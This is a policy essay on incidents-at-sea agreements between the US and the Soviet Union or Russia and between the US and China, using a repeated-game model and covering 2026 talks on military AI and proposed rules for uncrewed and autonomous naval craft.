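Russia inherited the agreement in 1991, and the reviews continued. In April 2016 Russian attack jets repeatedly flew past the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, once within an estimated 30 feet. The navies still met in Moscow on 8 June, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*. Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents* (2016) reports that they agreed to uphold the pact. They met again in Washington in July 2019 and, after missing a year because of the pandemic, in Moscow on 25 May 2021. They discussed ships and interceptions between aircraft at the 2021 meeting, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

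Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine nine months later. The American navy continued to treat the agreement as in force. In its message about underreporting, sent on 8 March 2022, less than two weeks after the invasion began, it told commanders to prepare evidence for the next consultations. The Navy's current instruction on the agreement dates from April 2021, and a commercial catalogue, GlobalSpec's *United States and Russian Federation Incidents at Sea Including Dangerous Military Activities* (2021), lists it as active. Neither government appears to have withdrawn, though the evidence is limited. It is unclear whether the yearly reviews have resumed.

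Moscow still sees some use in such agreements. The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* reported that in October 2026 Moscow offered one to Denmark, which was not among the twelve NATO members that had signed with the Soviet Union. Denmark turned the offer down, according to *Vedomosti*, another Russian newspaper. A government can have good reasons to refuse, such as the risk that signing would make its rival look responsible while the harassment continued.

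### The agreement or détente?

Incidents may have fallen after 1972 simply because of détente, a deliberate easing of tension between the superpowers that also produced the first limits on nuclear missiles. A Soviet captain who knew that Brezhnev wanted good relations had a reason to avoid incidents even without a table of signals. The timing of the agreement supports this explanation, since Moscow accepted talks only after Nixon had shown interest in arms control, and the two sides finished them in time for the summit.

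Incidents may also have fallen simply because an unusually bad run had ended. Governments tend to negotiate after such a run, and it is likely to be followed by a better one whatever they sign. McVadon's two figures aren't enough to separate these causes, because détente, the agreement and the end of the bad run all fall in the same two years.

One hard early test of the agreement came in October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposing sides. Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them and gives the agreement part of the credit. But both governments had strong reasons to avoid a fight that month, so their admirals might have been careful even without it.

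The 1980s are more informative because détente had collapsed but the agreement remained in force. If détente alone had reduced harassment, harassment should have returned to its old level after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Serious breaches did occur, including more shouldering, but Lehman still described incidents as far less frequent than in the 1960s. His administration was deeply suspicious of Soviet promises, so he had little political reason to overstate how well one had been kept, though his navy may have wanted to protect a forum it controlled.

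The practices that stopped are even stronger evidence. General goodwill can't easily explain why Soviet crews dropped a particular manoeuvre after the Americans complained about it, especially in 1983, one of the tensest years of the Cold War. However, nearly all the witnesses are American officers who took part, and some harassment would have ended anyway. For example, harassment during the search for the airliner's wreckage would have ended when the search did.

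Détente probably explains why the agreement was signed in 1972 rather than 1968, and it may account for part of the early fall in incidents. The agreement itself was probably responsible for much of the restraint that lasted after relations soured.

The Soviet Navy also had its own reason to protect the agreement. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on American delegations, thought the agreement set the navy apart from the rest of the Soviet armed forces because it let the navy deal directly with the United States Navy. Pedrozo, who opposes a similar agreement with China, agrees that it raised the Soviet Navy's prestige. This was the self-interest of a navy rather than a country, and advocates can't assume that every rival's navy would want the same thing.

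### Self-interest as a repeated game

A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates how rivals can keep to rules that no court enforces. Each time two navies meet, each decides whether to take care or to harass the other.

- If both take care, each gets R = 2.
- If one harasses and the other takes care, the harasser gets T = 3, perhaps by spoiling an exercise, and the careful navy gets −1.
- If both harass, each gets P = 0, because the danger of a collision cancels out the gains.

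In a single meeting, each navy does better by harassing the other, and the two face the same prisoner's dilemma that Brown, Gould and Hamilton saw in the decision to delegate to machines. But navies meet repeatedly. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a navy gives the next encounter compared with the present one. w is high for a patient navy that expects to keep meeting the same rival, and low for one that expects a war next month. Suppose each navy takes care until the other harasses it, then harasses at every later meeting.

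Taking care every time is worth R + wR + w²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − w). Harassing now brings T once and P ever after, for a total of T + wP/(1 − w). Care is at least as good when

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 0), or 1/3. A navy that values the next encounter at least a third as much as the current one has no reason to break the rules, even if it dislikes its rival and doesn't care about the rival's sailors.

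Uncrewed craft could change the result by making mutual harassment less harmful to both sides. If the only loss in a collision is a boat, P might rise from 0 to 1, which would raise the threshold to 1/2. The table shows the totals for a navy with w = 0.4.

| Situation | P | Lowest w at which care lasts | Value of always taking care | Value of harassing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed ships | 0 | 1/3 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
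| Uncrewed craft, cheaper to lose | 1 | 1/2 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| A state that gains from shared danger | 2.5 | None | 3.33 | 4.67 |

In the game, a navy would keep the rules with crewed ships and break them with uncrewed ones, even if it were no more hostile or impatient than before. This matches the worry that states will harass a rival's drones more readily because so little is at stake.

But this result assumes that T stays the same, and scaring an empty boat may be less rewarding than scaring a crew. If T fell from 3 to 2.5 as P rose to 1, the threshold would be 0.5/1.5, which is 1/3 again. Nobody has measured these payoffs, so we can't use the game to predict whether uncrewed craft will make rules harder to keep. That depends on how much removing crews reduces the harm from mutual harassment, compared with how much it reduces the reward for harassing.

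In the last row, P is higher than R, so the state prefers a dangerous sea to a calm one. A state might have this preference because danger keeps foreign ships away from a coast it claims. However patient such a state is, it gains nothing by taking care, because the supposed punishment is the outcome it prefers.

The game's navies punish a single breach forever, which is harsher than the real agreement. After the *Harlan County* breaches, the Americans complained and skipped some parties. If both sides harassed each other for just one encounter and then returned to care, a navy that breached would gain T − R = 1 now and lose w(R − P) = 2w later, so the threshold would be 1/2 even for crewed ships. Mild punishment therefore requires more patience, but unlike permanent punishment, it lets navies recover after a captain makes an honest mistake, an advantage that this version of the game leaves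 out.

The prestige the Soviet Navy gained would count as a higher R. Raising R to 2.5 halves the original threshold, to 1/6. Weinel's remark about chicken suggests that some officers thought harassment wasn't worth it even when the other side failed to respond. For them T was below R, so they needed no threat, only some assurance that the other navy felt the same.

### When self-interest is enough

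Both sides need to have something similar at risk for the rules to last. Each navy applies the threshold to its own payoffs, so the one with less to lose decides whether they last. In 1972 both navies had crews aboard, and Pedrozo notes that both sent ships around the world and wanted free access to the oceans. If country A used a cheap uncrewed boat to harass country B's crewed frigate, P might be 1 for country A and 0 for country B. With w at 0.4 for both, country B would want to keep the rules and country A would not.

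The agreement depends on each navy being able to see the other's breaches. Suppose a navy that breaks the rules keeps doing so until its rival notices. With crewed ships, the threshold is 1/3 if the rival notices every breach, 1/2 if it notices half of them, and 2/3 if it notices a quarter. This is why the American navy cares so much about wakes and camera angles. Some breaches leave little to photograph, such as the simulated attack from beyond visual range that its 2022 message mentions. A navy that quietly set its boats to fire sooner would leave even less evidence, at least until one of them fired.

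Making incidents visible to outsiders can also help. Kulkarni, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023), in *Crisis Avoidance*, found that states that break maritime rules in Asia suffer only reputational damage, and that poor data and selective reporting limit even that. The experts they consulted ranked regional centres with mandatory incident reporting as their top proposal. Such centres might deter a state that cares about its image, but navies would have to share details they prefer to keep secret.

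For such an agreement to hold, the same rivals must expect to keep meeting, at sea and preferably in regular talks. Repeated encounters at sea make a threat of retaliation effective. The yearly review gave both navies a routine way to return to careful behaviour after a breach. Cifrino's advice in 1980 reflects this, since cancelling the review to punish the Soviets would have removed the place where the Americans could get the behaviour stopped. A severe crisis weakens this condition when it matters most, because a government that expects war soon has little reason to value the next peaceful encounter.

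Finally, an agreement like this holds only if neither side wants the danger. The Soviet captains who steered into the *Yorktown* and the *Caron* did so deliberately, using the risk of a worse collision to push the Americans out, much as Russian pilots may have done with the American Reaper drone in 2023. Rules alone won't stop a state that creates danger on purpose, and Shugart warns in a report for CNAS that in a crisis the other side might treat a breach as grounds for escalation.

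Even then, rules can sometimes limit the harm. China and India had agreed to restrict weapons along their disputed border, and Shugart suggests that this is partly why their soldiers fought with fists and clubs rather than guns in 2020, though men still died. But a state that benefits from danger will keep creating it until the danger becomes less useful. In the game, a rival with P at 2.5 would consider taking care only if outside pressure brought P below 2, for example through sanctions or an escort that makes harassment fail.

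## Rules between the United States and China

The United States and China are the hardest test of the claim that self-interest is enough. American ships and aircraft regularly patrol near China's coast, while Chinese forces seldom operate near the American coast, so a rule about close encounters restrains the two sides differently. China may benefit from some danger if the risk persuades American forces to stay away. Yet the two governments have made agreements about these encounters since 1998, and in November 2026 their officers met in Shanghai to review the rules.

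Most of the dangerous encounters happen in or above China's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, where it controls fishing and minerals. The United States maintains that foreign forces may gather intelligence there, as they may on the high seas. China considers military surveillance in the zone hostile and illegal.

### Talks without rules

The two defence ministries began by agreeing to hold regular talks. The US Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), usually called the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, provides for a yearly meeting of two or three days, with an admiral or general leading each delegation. It lists topics the delegations might discuss, such as how ships should communicate when they meet, but contains no rules of conduct. Both sides must approve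 the agenda, so either can keep an awkward subject off it.

The American and Soviet navies had agreed on rules before they began their yearly talks. An American admiral who complained to his Chinese counterpart in 1998 could cite no shared text except the general traffic rules for ships.

The collision near Hainan on 1 April 2001, in which a Chinese fighter pilot died, tested this arrangement. The Americans said their EP-3 surveillance aircraft had been flying straight and level, but the Chinese said it had turned suddenly into the fighter. The 1998 agreement allows for special meetings if both sides want one, and they held one on Guam that September. The yearly meetings continued. A year after the collision, delegations met in Shanghai in what the US Department of Defense's *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (2002) called a "professional and cooperative atmosphere".

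The meetings did not prevent another confrontation in March 2009, when five Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship, south of Hainan. Only one belonged to the navy. The others were trawlers and civilian patrol vessels, so rules between the two navies would not have covered them. The Federation of American Scientists judged the 1998 agreement "evidently inadequate" and suggested that the two countries negotiate something like the American agreement with Russia.

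### The texts of 2014 and 2015

China had long refused to make such an agreement, because it implied that China was an adversary like the Soviet Union. Its position changed in about 2014, according to a press summary published by US Pacific Command. Both governments had recognised that they could not settle their legal dispute but had to prevent a chance encounter from wrecking their relations.

In April 2014 the US and Chinese navies and 19 others adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in Qingdao, China. The voluntary code calls for naval ships and aircraft to keep a safe distance, use a shared list of signals and avoid simulated attacks, much as the 1972 agreement does. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, quoted by MarineLink, thought it could prevent only accidents caused by "reckless or somewhat overly assertive navy captains". That is a fair description of its limits,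 though a few such captains can do a lot of harm.

Contacts between the two militaries were fairly warm that summer. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* notes that China's navy took part for the first time in RIMPAC, a large American-led exercise off Hawaii. Weeks later, in August, a Chinese fighter intercepted an American P-8 patrol aircraft. According to the American account in The National Interest's *MOUs*, the fighter brought its wingtip within 20 feet of the P-8, then rolled over it at a distance of 45 feet. China's defence ministry said its pilot had kept a safe distance.

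The incident sped up negotiations. Officers from both countries held five week-long meetings over eight weeks, according to *When Eagle Meets Dragon*, an essay on the website of the naval scholar Andrew Erickson. The talks also followed up on confidence-building measures that Xi Jinping had suggested to President Obama in June 2013.

The result was the US Department of Defense's *Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014), a non-binding memorandum dated 10 November. It mostly restates rules that both countries had already accepted, including the collision regulations, which "apply to all vessels flagged by both Sides", including warships. The two ministries left their disagreement about the exclusive economic zone unresolved. The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) explains that the memorandum is "without prejudice" to either side's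 legal position, so neither conceded anything by signing it.

A companion text, the US Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014), covers advance notice rather than conduct. In September 2015 the ministries added rules for encounters between aircraft in the US Department of Defense's *Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters (Supplement)* (2015). Another agreement from that period governs use of a military crisis hotline.

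The air rules give pilots wide discretion. Crews should follow them "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", a phrase that The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) cites as typical. A pilot whose mission is to drive a patrol away could claim that this wording permits almost any manoeuvre. Under the supplement, crews should also avoid rude language and gestures, although The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents* found no evidence that insults had played a part in any recent encounter.

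Bonnie Glaser, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, pointed out that there was no penalty for breaking the memorandum. The 1972 agreement had no penalties either, so their absence alone doesn't make rules fail.

Southeast Asian governments have since adopted ASEAN's *Guidelines for Air Military Encounters* (2018), which cover unintentional encounters over the high seas. The guidelines do not specify a safe distance between aircraft, leaving each air force to consult its own national rules and international guidance.

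### Two accounts of the same encounter

Compliance is hard to judge because the governments, and sometimes people on the same side, disagree about what went wrong. In September 2015, days before the ministries finished the air rules, a Chinese aircraft intercepted an American RC-135 surveillance plane. The crew called the intercept "unsafe", but The Diplomat's *No More Dangerous Intercepts for US, China Miltary Aircraft?* (2015) reports that a Pentagon spokesman saw no indication of a near collision.

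The table compares the official accounts of four later encounters.

| Encounter | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Near Gaven Reef, South China Sea, September 2018 | A Chinese destroyer came within 45 yards of the destroyer *Decatur* | The *Decatur* entered waters around Chinese islands, and the Chinese ship warned it to leave |
| South China Sea, December 2022 | A fighter flew within 20 feet of the nose of an RC-135, which had to take evasive action | The RC-135 ignored warnings, changed its flight path abruptly and approached the fighter |
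| Taiwan Strait, June 2023 | A Chinese destroyer crossed the bow of the destroyer *Chung-Hoon* at about 150 yards | The Chinese ship responded lawfully and safely to American provocation |
| South China Sea, October 2023 | A fighter came within 10 feet of a B-52 bomber at night | American aircraft had come to China's doorstep to show off their strength, which caused the danger |

In most of these cases, the Americans objected to how close the Chinese came, while the Chinese objected to the Americans being there at all, and both complaints could be true. Because the memorandum leaves the legal dispute open, China can describe a close pass as law enforcement, and the United States can describe a patrol as routine navigation even if Beijing finds it threatening.

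In the December 2022 case, the American and Chinese accounts conflict, and both governments released video. The American account is more plausible, because an RC-135 is a large four-engined jet and a fighter pilot who wanted to keep away from it could almost certainly have done so.

China accuses American crews of the same behaviour. In October 2023 its defence ministry released video that it said showed the American destroyer *Ralph Johnson* cutting across the bow of a Chinese warship that August.

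The same month, the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the whole decade before. It judged for itself which intercepts were risky and did not say how many flights passed without trouble. Even so, a rise that large is unlikely to come only from better record-keeping. The air rules had been in place since 2015 and did not prevent it.

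According to the Pentagon, such intercepts became much rarer after President Biden met Xi near San Francisco in November 2023, even though the rules had not changed. Chinese pilots probably flew closer when Beijing wanted to apply pressure and kept further away when it wanted to ease tensions. The memorandum itself seems to have had little effect. But Chinese crews usually seem to do what their leaders want, so they would probably follow a rule that those leaders cared about.

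### Why China is wary of such rules

Zhou Bo, an honorary fellow of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, made the Chinese case in *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done* (2015), soon after the memorandum. He argued that every potentially deadly encounter had taken place in China's exclusive economic zone and had resulted from American reconnaissance, so there would be no incidents if the Americans stayed away. The encounters were not really unplanned either, since Chinese crews were responding to what they saw as an unfriendly act.

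Zhou also worried that rules of behaviour would make the patrols look acceptable. A rule that makes a Chinese captain keep a safe distance from a ship spying on China protects the spying. He wrote that China would not "legalize" American military activity in the zone, whatever rules it signed.

This makes some sense even to a reader who rejects China's view of the law. Rules that make patrols safer also make them easier to continue. If the risk of losing an aircraft helps discourage US patrols, China gives up some of its leverage whenever it agrees to fly more carefully. The United States gives up nothing comparable, because it has few Chinese patrols to harass.

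The Americans reply that China is free to patrol off their coast too. Zhou found this hypocritical, given that China couldn't do so in 2014. That objection has weakened as the Chinese navy has grown. In September 2015 five Chinese warships passed through American territorial waters off Alaska's Aleutian Islands, and the Pentagon accepted that this was lawful. A navy that sails so far has more use for rules protecting distant patrols, though China's main interest is still near its own coast.

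Chinese writers often add that agreements will achieve little without trust. Zhou thought operational guidelines could not make up for a lack of trust. More recently, the China Daily editorial *To show its sincerity for talks, US should rein in its allies* (2026) complained of a Dutch frigate near the Paracel Islands and a Canadian one in the Taiwan Strait, and argued that mutual trust would have no substance unless Washington restrained such allies. The United States could not meet that condition on its own, since the Dutch and Canadian governments decide where their frigates go.

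In practice, China has agreed to such measures without waiting for trust. Zhou himself praised the memorandum because it addressed the sailors and airmen who meet each other and applied wherever they met. He expected the lack of confidence between the two countries to lead to more such measures, which is close to the argument from self-interest.

### American doubts

Many American analysts think the problem was deliberate disregard for the rules, not a shortage of them. In their view, Chinese crews knew the collision regulations when they surrounded the *Impeccable* and ignored them to make surveillance so risky that the United States would give it up. The rise and fall in intercepts after 2021 fits this interpretation quite well.

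American officials also complain that China treats military contacts as a reward for good relations and withdraws them as a punishment. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended the maritime talks in response, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. The talks did not resume until April 2024, and the two sides have since met twice a year. China also suspended the hotline and agreed to restore it in November 2023, but contacts have been limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

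By contrast, the Soviet Navy kept meeting the Americans after the invasion of Afghanistan, when relations were at least as bad. Suspending talks over political quarrels makes them less likely to take place when the American and Chinese navies most need them.

The United States has also used contacts this way. The Congressional Research Service (2005) recounts that after the EP-3 collision the Pentagon reviewed its exchanges with China sceptically and resumed them only cautiously. A 1999 American law restricts what Chinese officers may learn during such exchanges, according to DVIDS, the American military's media service. Neither government has consistently kept safety talks separate from the rest of the relationship.

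In a 2012 article subtitled "A Recipe for Disaster", Pedrozo argued that an incidents-at-sea agreement with China would harm the United States. He thought the existing rules were sufficient if China obeyed them. He also argued that China would use negotiations to press for limits on American surveillance, and that a formal agreement would give the Chinese navy the standing that the Soviet Navy had enjoyed.

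The 2014 memorandum is a partial test of these predictions. Pedrozo was right that an agreement would raise China's standing. Zhou welcomed the memorandum as American recognition of China's growing strength and compared it with the agreement between the two Cold War superpowers. But American surveillance flights continued, and the United States conceded nothing about where its forces could go. It is debatable whether a little extra prestige for the Chinese navy is harmful, especially since the same kind of prestige gave Soviet admirals a reason to keep their agreement working. Because the memorandum is weaker than the binding agreement Pedrozo opposed, a stronger one might still have had the effects he feared.

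### Controlling a crisis

Chinese military doctrine treats crises as something leaders should keep under control, which doesn't fully match either argument. Under China's 2015 defence white paper, the armed forces are to control major crises and handle possible chain reactions while defending the country's territory. On that view, an accidental fight is a failure of command, whoever provoked it. China would therefore have its own reason to prevent one, even if American patrols continued and trust never improved.

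The doctrine also complicates the American view that Beijing wants danger. A government can use risk as pressure only if it can decide how much to apply and when to stop. Beijing has that control when it orders a pilot to fly 20 feet from an American aircraft, but not when software causes a patrol boat to open fire. China could therefore want rules for such boats even while its pilots continued to harass patrols.

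The Chinese Communist Party also has a domestic political reason to dislike weapons that start fights by themselves, since it insists on commanding the army. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, published in War on the Rocks, Erica Lonergan (2026) writes that Chinese leaders worry about AI as a threat to the security of the regime and the Party as well as to international stability. She also cites an official Chinese paper from 2021, which warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

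Believing they can control escalation can make leaders careless. Burgess Laird's 2017 CNAS study of Chinese military writings found considerable confidence that commanders could manage escalation and comparatively little attention to how it might happen inadvertently. A commander who thinks he can stop a clash at any point may accept a close pass that a more cautious one would forbid. American commanders can be overconfident too.

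### The agreements and talks of 2026

President Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, and two weeks later the two militaries held a round of the maritime talks in Hawaii. The American command said the forum was meant to reduce unsafe and unprofessional behaviour. The Chinese navy agreed that communication helps crews avoid misperceptions but restated its opposition to "close-in reconnaissance", according to Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026).

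Xi's state visit to Washington in late September produced two further plans, and each government gave more publicity to a different one. The White House announced a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Lonergan adds that the plans include no way to enforce or verify them, and she treats them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

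China's foreign ministry announced on 26 September that the two countries would speed up and finish a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. The American statements after the summit did not mention the memorandum, according to Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*. The omission may mean little, because defence officials from both countries discussed crisis communication and prevention in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Pentagon said they had talked about additional channels and quick ways to exchange information, but gave no details.

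News reports differ on whether this was the crisis working group's first meeting or its fourth. Defense-Aerospace (2020) carried a notice of a "first" meeting by video in October 2020, so this one was probably the fourth overall and the first since the September announcement. The two sides had already agreed in 2020 that timely communication in a crisis was important, but the hotline was suspended less than two years later.

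The maritime talks continued from 18 to 20 November in Shanghai. Officers reviewed how both sides had applied the rules of behaviour over the year and discussed ways to improve safety, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The published accounts don't mention uncrewed craft. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) says the two sides also settled the topics for the next working group in 2027, but doesn't list them.

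On 19 November, while those officers were meeting, Trump and Xi held talks in Shenzhen. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described the understanding in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation" should start without a person.

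China's official account was more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In November 2024, Biden and Xi had reached a narrower and clearer agreement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. By early December, the new understanding seemed to be based on a television interview and a sentence from a summary. Neither government appeared to have published a joint text or a finished crisis memorandum.

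These statements fit the idea that Beijing finds it easier to promise control over machines than to accept American patrols. But they are weak evidence for it, because such a vague promise commits either side to almost nothing.

### What would apply to two machines

If country A were the United States and country B were China, officials dealing with the clash at the reef would have many agreements to consult.

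| Text | What it covers | Would it govern two autonomous boats that met by chance? |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 consultation agreement | Yearly talks on maritime safety | No, but officers could discuss the clash afterwards |
| 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea | Distance, signals and simulated attacks between naval ships and aircraft | Doubtful, because it assumes crews who can signal and reply |
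| 2014 memorandum on encounters | Similar conduct between the two militaries | Partly, through the collision regulations it restates |
| 2015 air supplement | Conduct of military aircraft that meet | No, and its rules for aircrew would not suit drones |
| 2014 memorandum on notification | Notice of major military activities | No |
| 2015 hotline agreement | Calls in a military crisis | Only after the clash |
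| Crisis-communication memorandum, not yet published | Crisis communication and prevention | Probably only after the clash |
| 2026 AI incident channel | AI incidents, so far undefined | Perhaps, but only after the clash |
| November 2026 understanding | Human involvement in military uses of AI | Probably not |

The collision regulations are the most useful of these measures, since a boat that ran straight at another at 30 knots would probably break them, but they don't cover when a vessel may open fire. The hotline and the AI channel might help ministers after a clash, if someone in Beijing answered. No talks in 2026 are known to have produced a rule for the 19 seconds before the first burst.

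Bessent's broader wording comes closest to covering boat B's decision to fire, because it was a military decision made by software. His narrower wording would exclude it, because one burst from a patrol boat is not a major operation. Even under the broader wording, Chinese officials could say that a human was involved, because someone approved the 300-metre rule before the boat left port.

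## Writing rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems

Naval officers and diplomats wrote nearly all of these texts for craft with people aboard. Many clauses suit an uncrewed boat just as well, but others would let a government claim that the text doesn't cover uncrewed craft. Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, has found many of these gaps and made the most detailed proposals for closing them.

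### What fails when nobody is aboard

Under the law of the sea, a warship must have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. The 1972 agreement defines warships similarly and counts only crewed machines as aircraft. That is why Shugart could write in War on the Rocks that the Russian pilots who harassed the Reaper in 2023 would have broken the agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

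The 2014 memorandum between the United States and China has the same weakness, though it is harder to find. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, the memorandum defines a military vessel by reference to an article of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and a paragraph of the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, and the resulting definition seems to exclude uncrewed craft. Founders Pledge helped to fund Shugart's research and so had some interest in finding gaps, but this one looks real because the convention's definition of a warship requires a crew. The gap could matter a good deal because, under the memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent. If a Chinese crew took another American glider, as one did in 2016, China's lawyers could argue that the glider was not a military vessel.

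The table lists other clauses that cause trouble, mostly from Shugart's article. The duty to rescue comes from Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*.

| Provision | Where it appears | Problem with nobody aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a proper look-out | Collision regulations | They assume a person who can see and hear |
| Hold the master responsible | Collision regulations | They don't explain how responsibility passes to a remote operator |
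| Talk by radio | 2014 Code and memorandum | The craft may lack the usual frequencies |
| Don't shine lights at a bridge or lasers at people | 2014 memorandum | It gives no guidance on blinding sensors or jamming control links |
| Avoid collisions in the air | 2015 air supplement | The wording is ambiguous for uncrewed aircraft, especially when two of them meet |
| Rescue people in danger | Law of the sea | The craft may be able to do little more than report their position |

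Under Rule 1, the *International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea* (1972) apply to "all vessels" on the high seas. Breaking Defense describes keeping a look-out as a precaution that an uncrewed vessel by definition can't take. That may be too strict, since an officer ashore who watches a boat's cameras and listens to its microphones is arguably keeping a look-out. It is much less clear whether software can keep one, and after a collision each government would choose the interpretation that suited it.

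Radio silence from an uncrewed boat is also harder to interpret, because the boat may not have a radio. When a frigate doesn't answer three calls, its crew is probably ignoring them on purpose, and a careful officer nearby would prepare for trouble.

The lack of a rule on jamming may be the most dangerous gap. Founders Pledge expects that many remotely piloted craft will switch to autonomous functions when they lose contact with their operators. A crew that jams such a craft to make it harmless could instead make it autonomous during an encounter. The memorandum discourages crews from shining a lamp at a ship's bridge, but not from jamming.

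The Code also needs to be extended underwater, where small uncrewed submarines are hard to detect. *Where Is Singapore's New Underwater Naval Protocol?* by Parameswaran examines efforts to do this.

### The code for autonomous cargo ships

Rules for autonomous civilian ships are further along. In 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency responsible for the collision regulations, produced a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships. According to Shugart's CNAS report, in early 2024 the IMO expected voluntary guidance to take effect in 2025 and a mandatory version in 2028. The voluntary code came a year late, so the 2028 date looks optimistic.

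The code doesn't cover patrol boats, but it could still influence the rules for them. The 1972 agreement and the 2014 memorandum both take their traffic rules from civilian shipping. If the IMO eventually settles what counts as a look-out on an uncrewed ship, two navies could adopt that definition instead of negotiating their own.

Civilian rules aren't enough, however. A cargo ship's owner wants it to avoid other vessels, but boat A is at the reef to obstruct them. And no shipping code will specify when boat B may open fire.

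### An agreement on autonomous incidents

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed a new "international autonomous incidents agreement" that would set rules for how autonomous craft behave around a rival's forces, mainly in the air and at sea. It wouldn't have to be legally binding, but the two sides would need to write it down so that each knew what to expect. It could also provide for each side to notify the other before sending autonomous craft into a disputed area, and for officers to consult afterwards, perhaps over a hotline.

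Besides the 1972 agreement, prize law has been proposed as a model for rules on autonomous systems. From the 12th century, European states developed rules on which ships a captain could attack in wartime, how ships had to identify themselves and how captors had to treat a crew. Governments needed these rules because they couldn't reach their captains at sea. An autonomous boat out of radio contact is in a similar position, but it can't use judgement, as a captain could, when the rules don't fit.

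Horowitz and Scharre think the best rules are self-enforcing, meaning that a side hurts itself by breaking them. For example, armies have a selfish reason to spare soldiers who surrender, because enemies who expect to be killed will fight to the end. Some traffic rules are also self-enforcing. If two boats meet head-on and each is supposed to turn right, the one that turns left causes a crash that damages both. But a rule against crowding a rival's patrol boat isn't self-enforcing, because the side that breaks it may gain control of a disputed reef.

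They also suggest a "shoot-second posture", in which autonomous craft fire only if someone fires at them first. A country could declare this alone, and if every country did so, the result could be stable. At the reef, boat B wouldn't have fired at a boat that was only charging towards it, so boat A wouldn't have fired back. The posture would therefore prevent many clashes caused by interactions between working systems, but not one caused by a malfunction. If boat B's sensors registered a wave as a muzzle flash, boat B would fire first, and boat A would then correctly fire back.

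### Shugart's three routes

Shugart turned the idea into specific amendments. Few people had worked on such rules when he began. According to Founders Pledge, one participant in the workshop that tested his draft thought people had spent more hours on them that day than in all the time before.

He prefers rules of conduct to a ban on autonomous weapons, and he thinks a ban has little chance of success. Israel's Harpy, a drone that detects radar signals and crashes into the radar emitting them, already comes close to what a ban would forbid. Autonomy is also mostly software, which a navy can add to a system later.

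In the quickest of his three routes, the United States would declare that its uncrewed craft will follow the 2014 and 2015 memorandums and the Code, whatever China does. He would like nine other countries, including Japan, Australia, the Philippines and Indonesia, to make a similar declaration about the Code. Each country could suspend its declaration at any time.

The United States could also use the existing maritime talks with China to negotiate short amendments extending the current texts to uncrewed craft. Each side would promise to follow international guidance as far as practicable until the shipping and aviation agencies finished their own revisions.

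A fuller agreement would go beyond the existing texts. It would provide radio frequencies, where feasible, for crewed ships to contact uncrewed ones, and it would prohibit blinding the uncrewed ships' navigation sensors or interfering with their control links. Either side could exempt its craft from these rules for as long as it needed to, but not from a ban on carrying nuclear weapons. Shugart recommends pursuing the three routes in order, each building on the one before.

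The fuller agreement would also include a way to announce that a craft has "gone rogue", meaning that its owner no longer controls it. Boats already signal that they are unable to manoeuvre by showing two red lights, one above the other. But a boat with faulty software may not detect that anything is wrong, so the warning would often have to come from the owner, through a hotline or a radio broadcast. A dishonest owner could send the same warning as cover for an attack. To discourage this, the agreement could let the other side disable any craft declared rogue. An owner who lied would then lose the craft, which would make the warning easier to believe.

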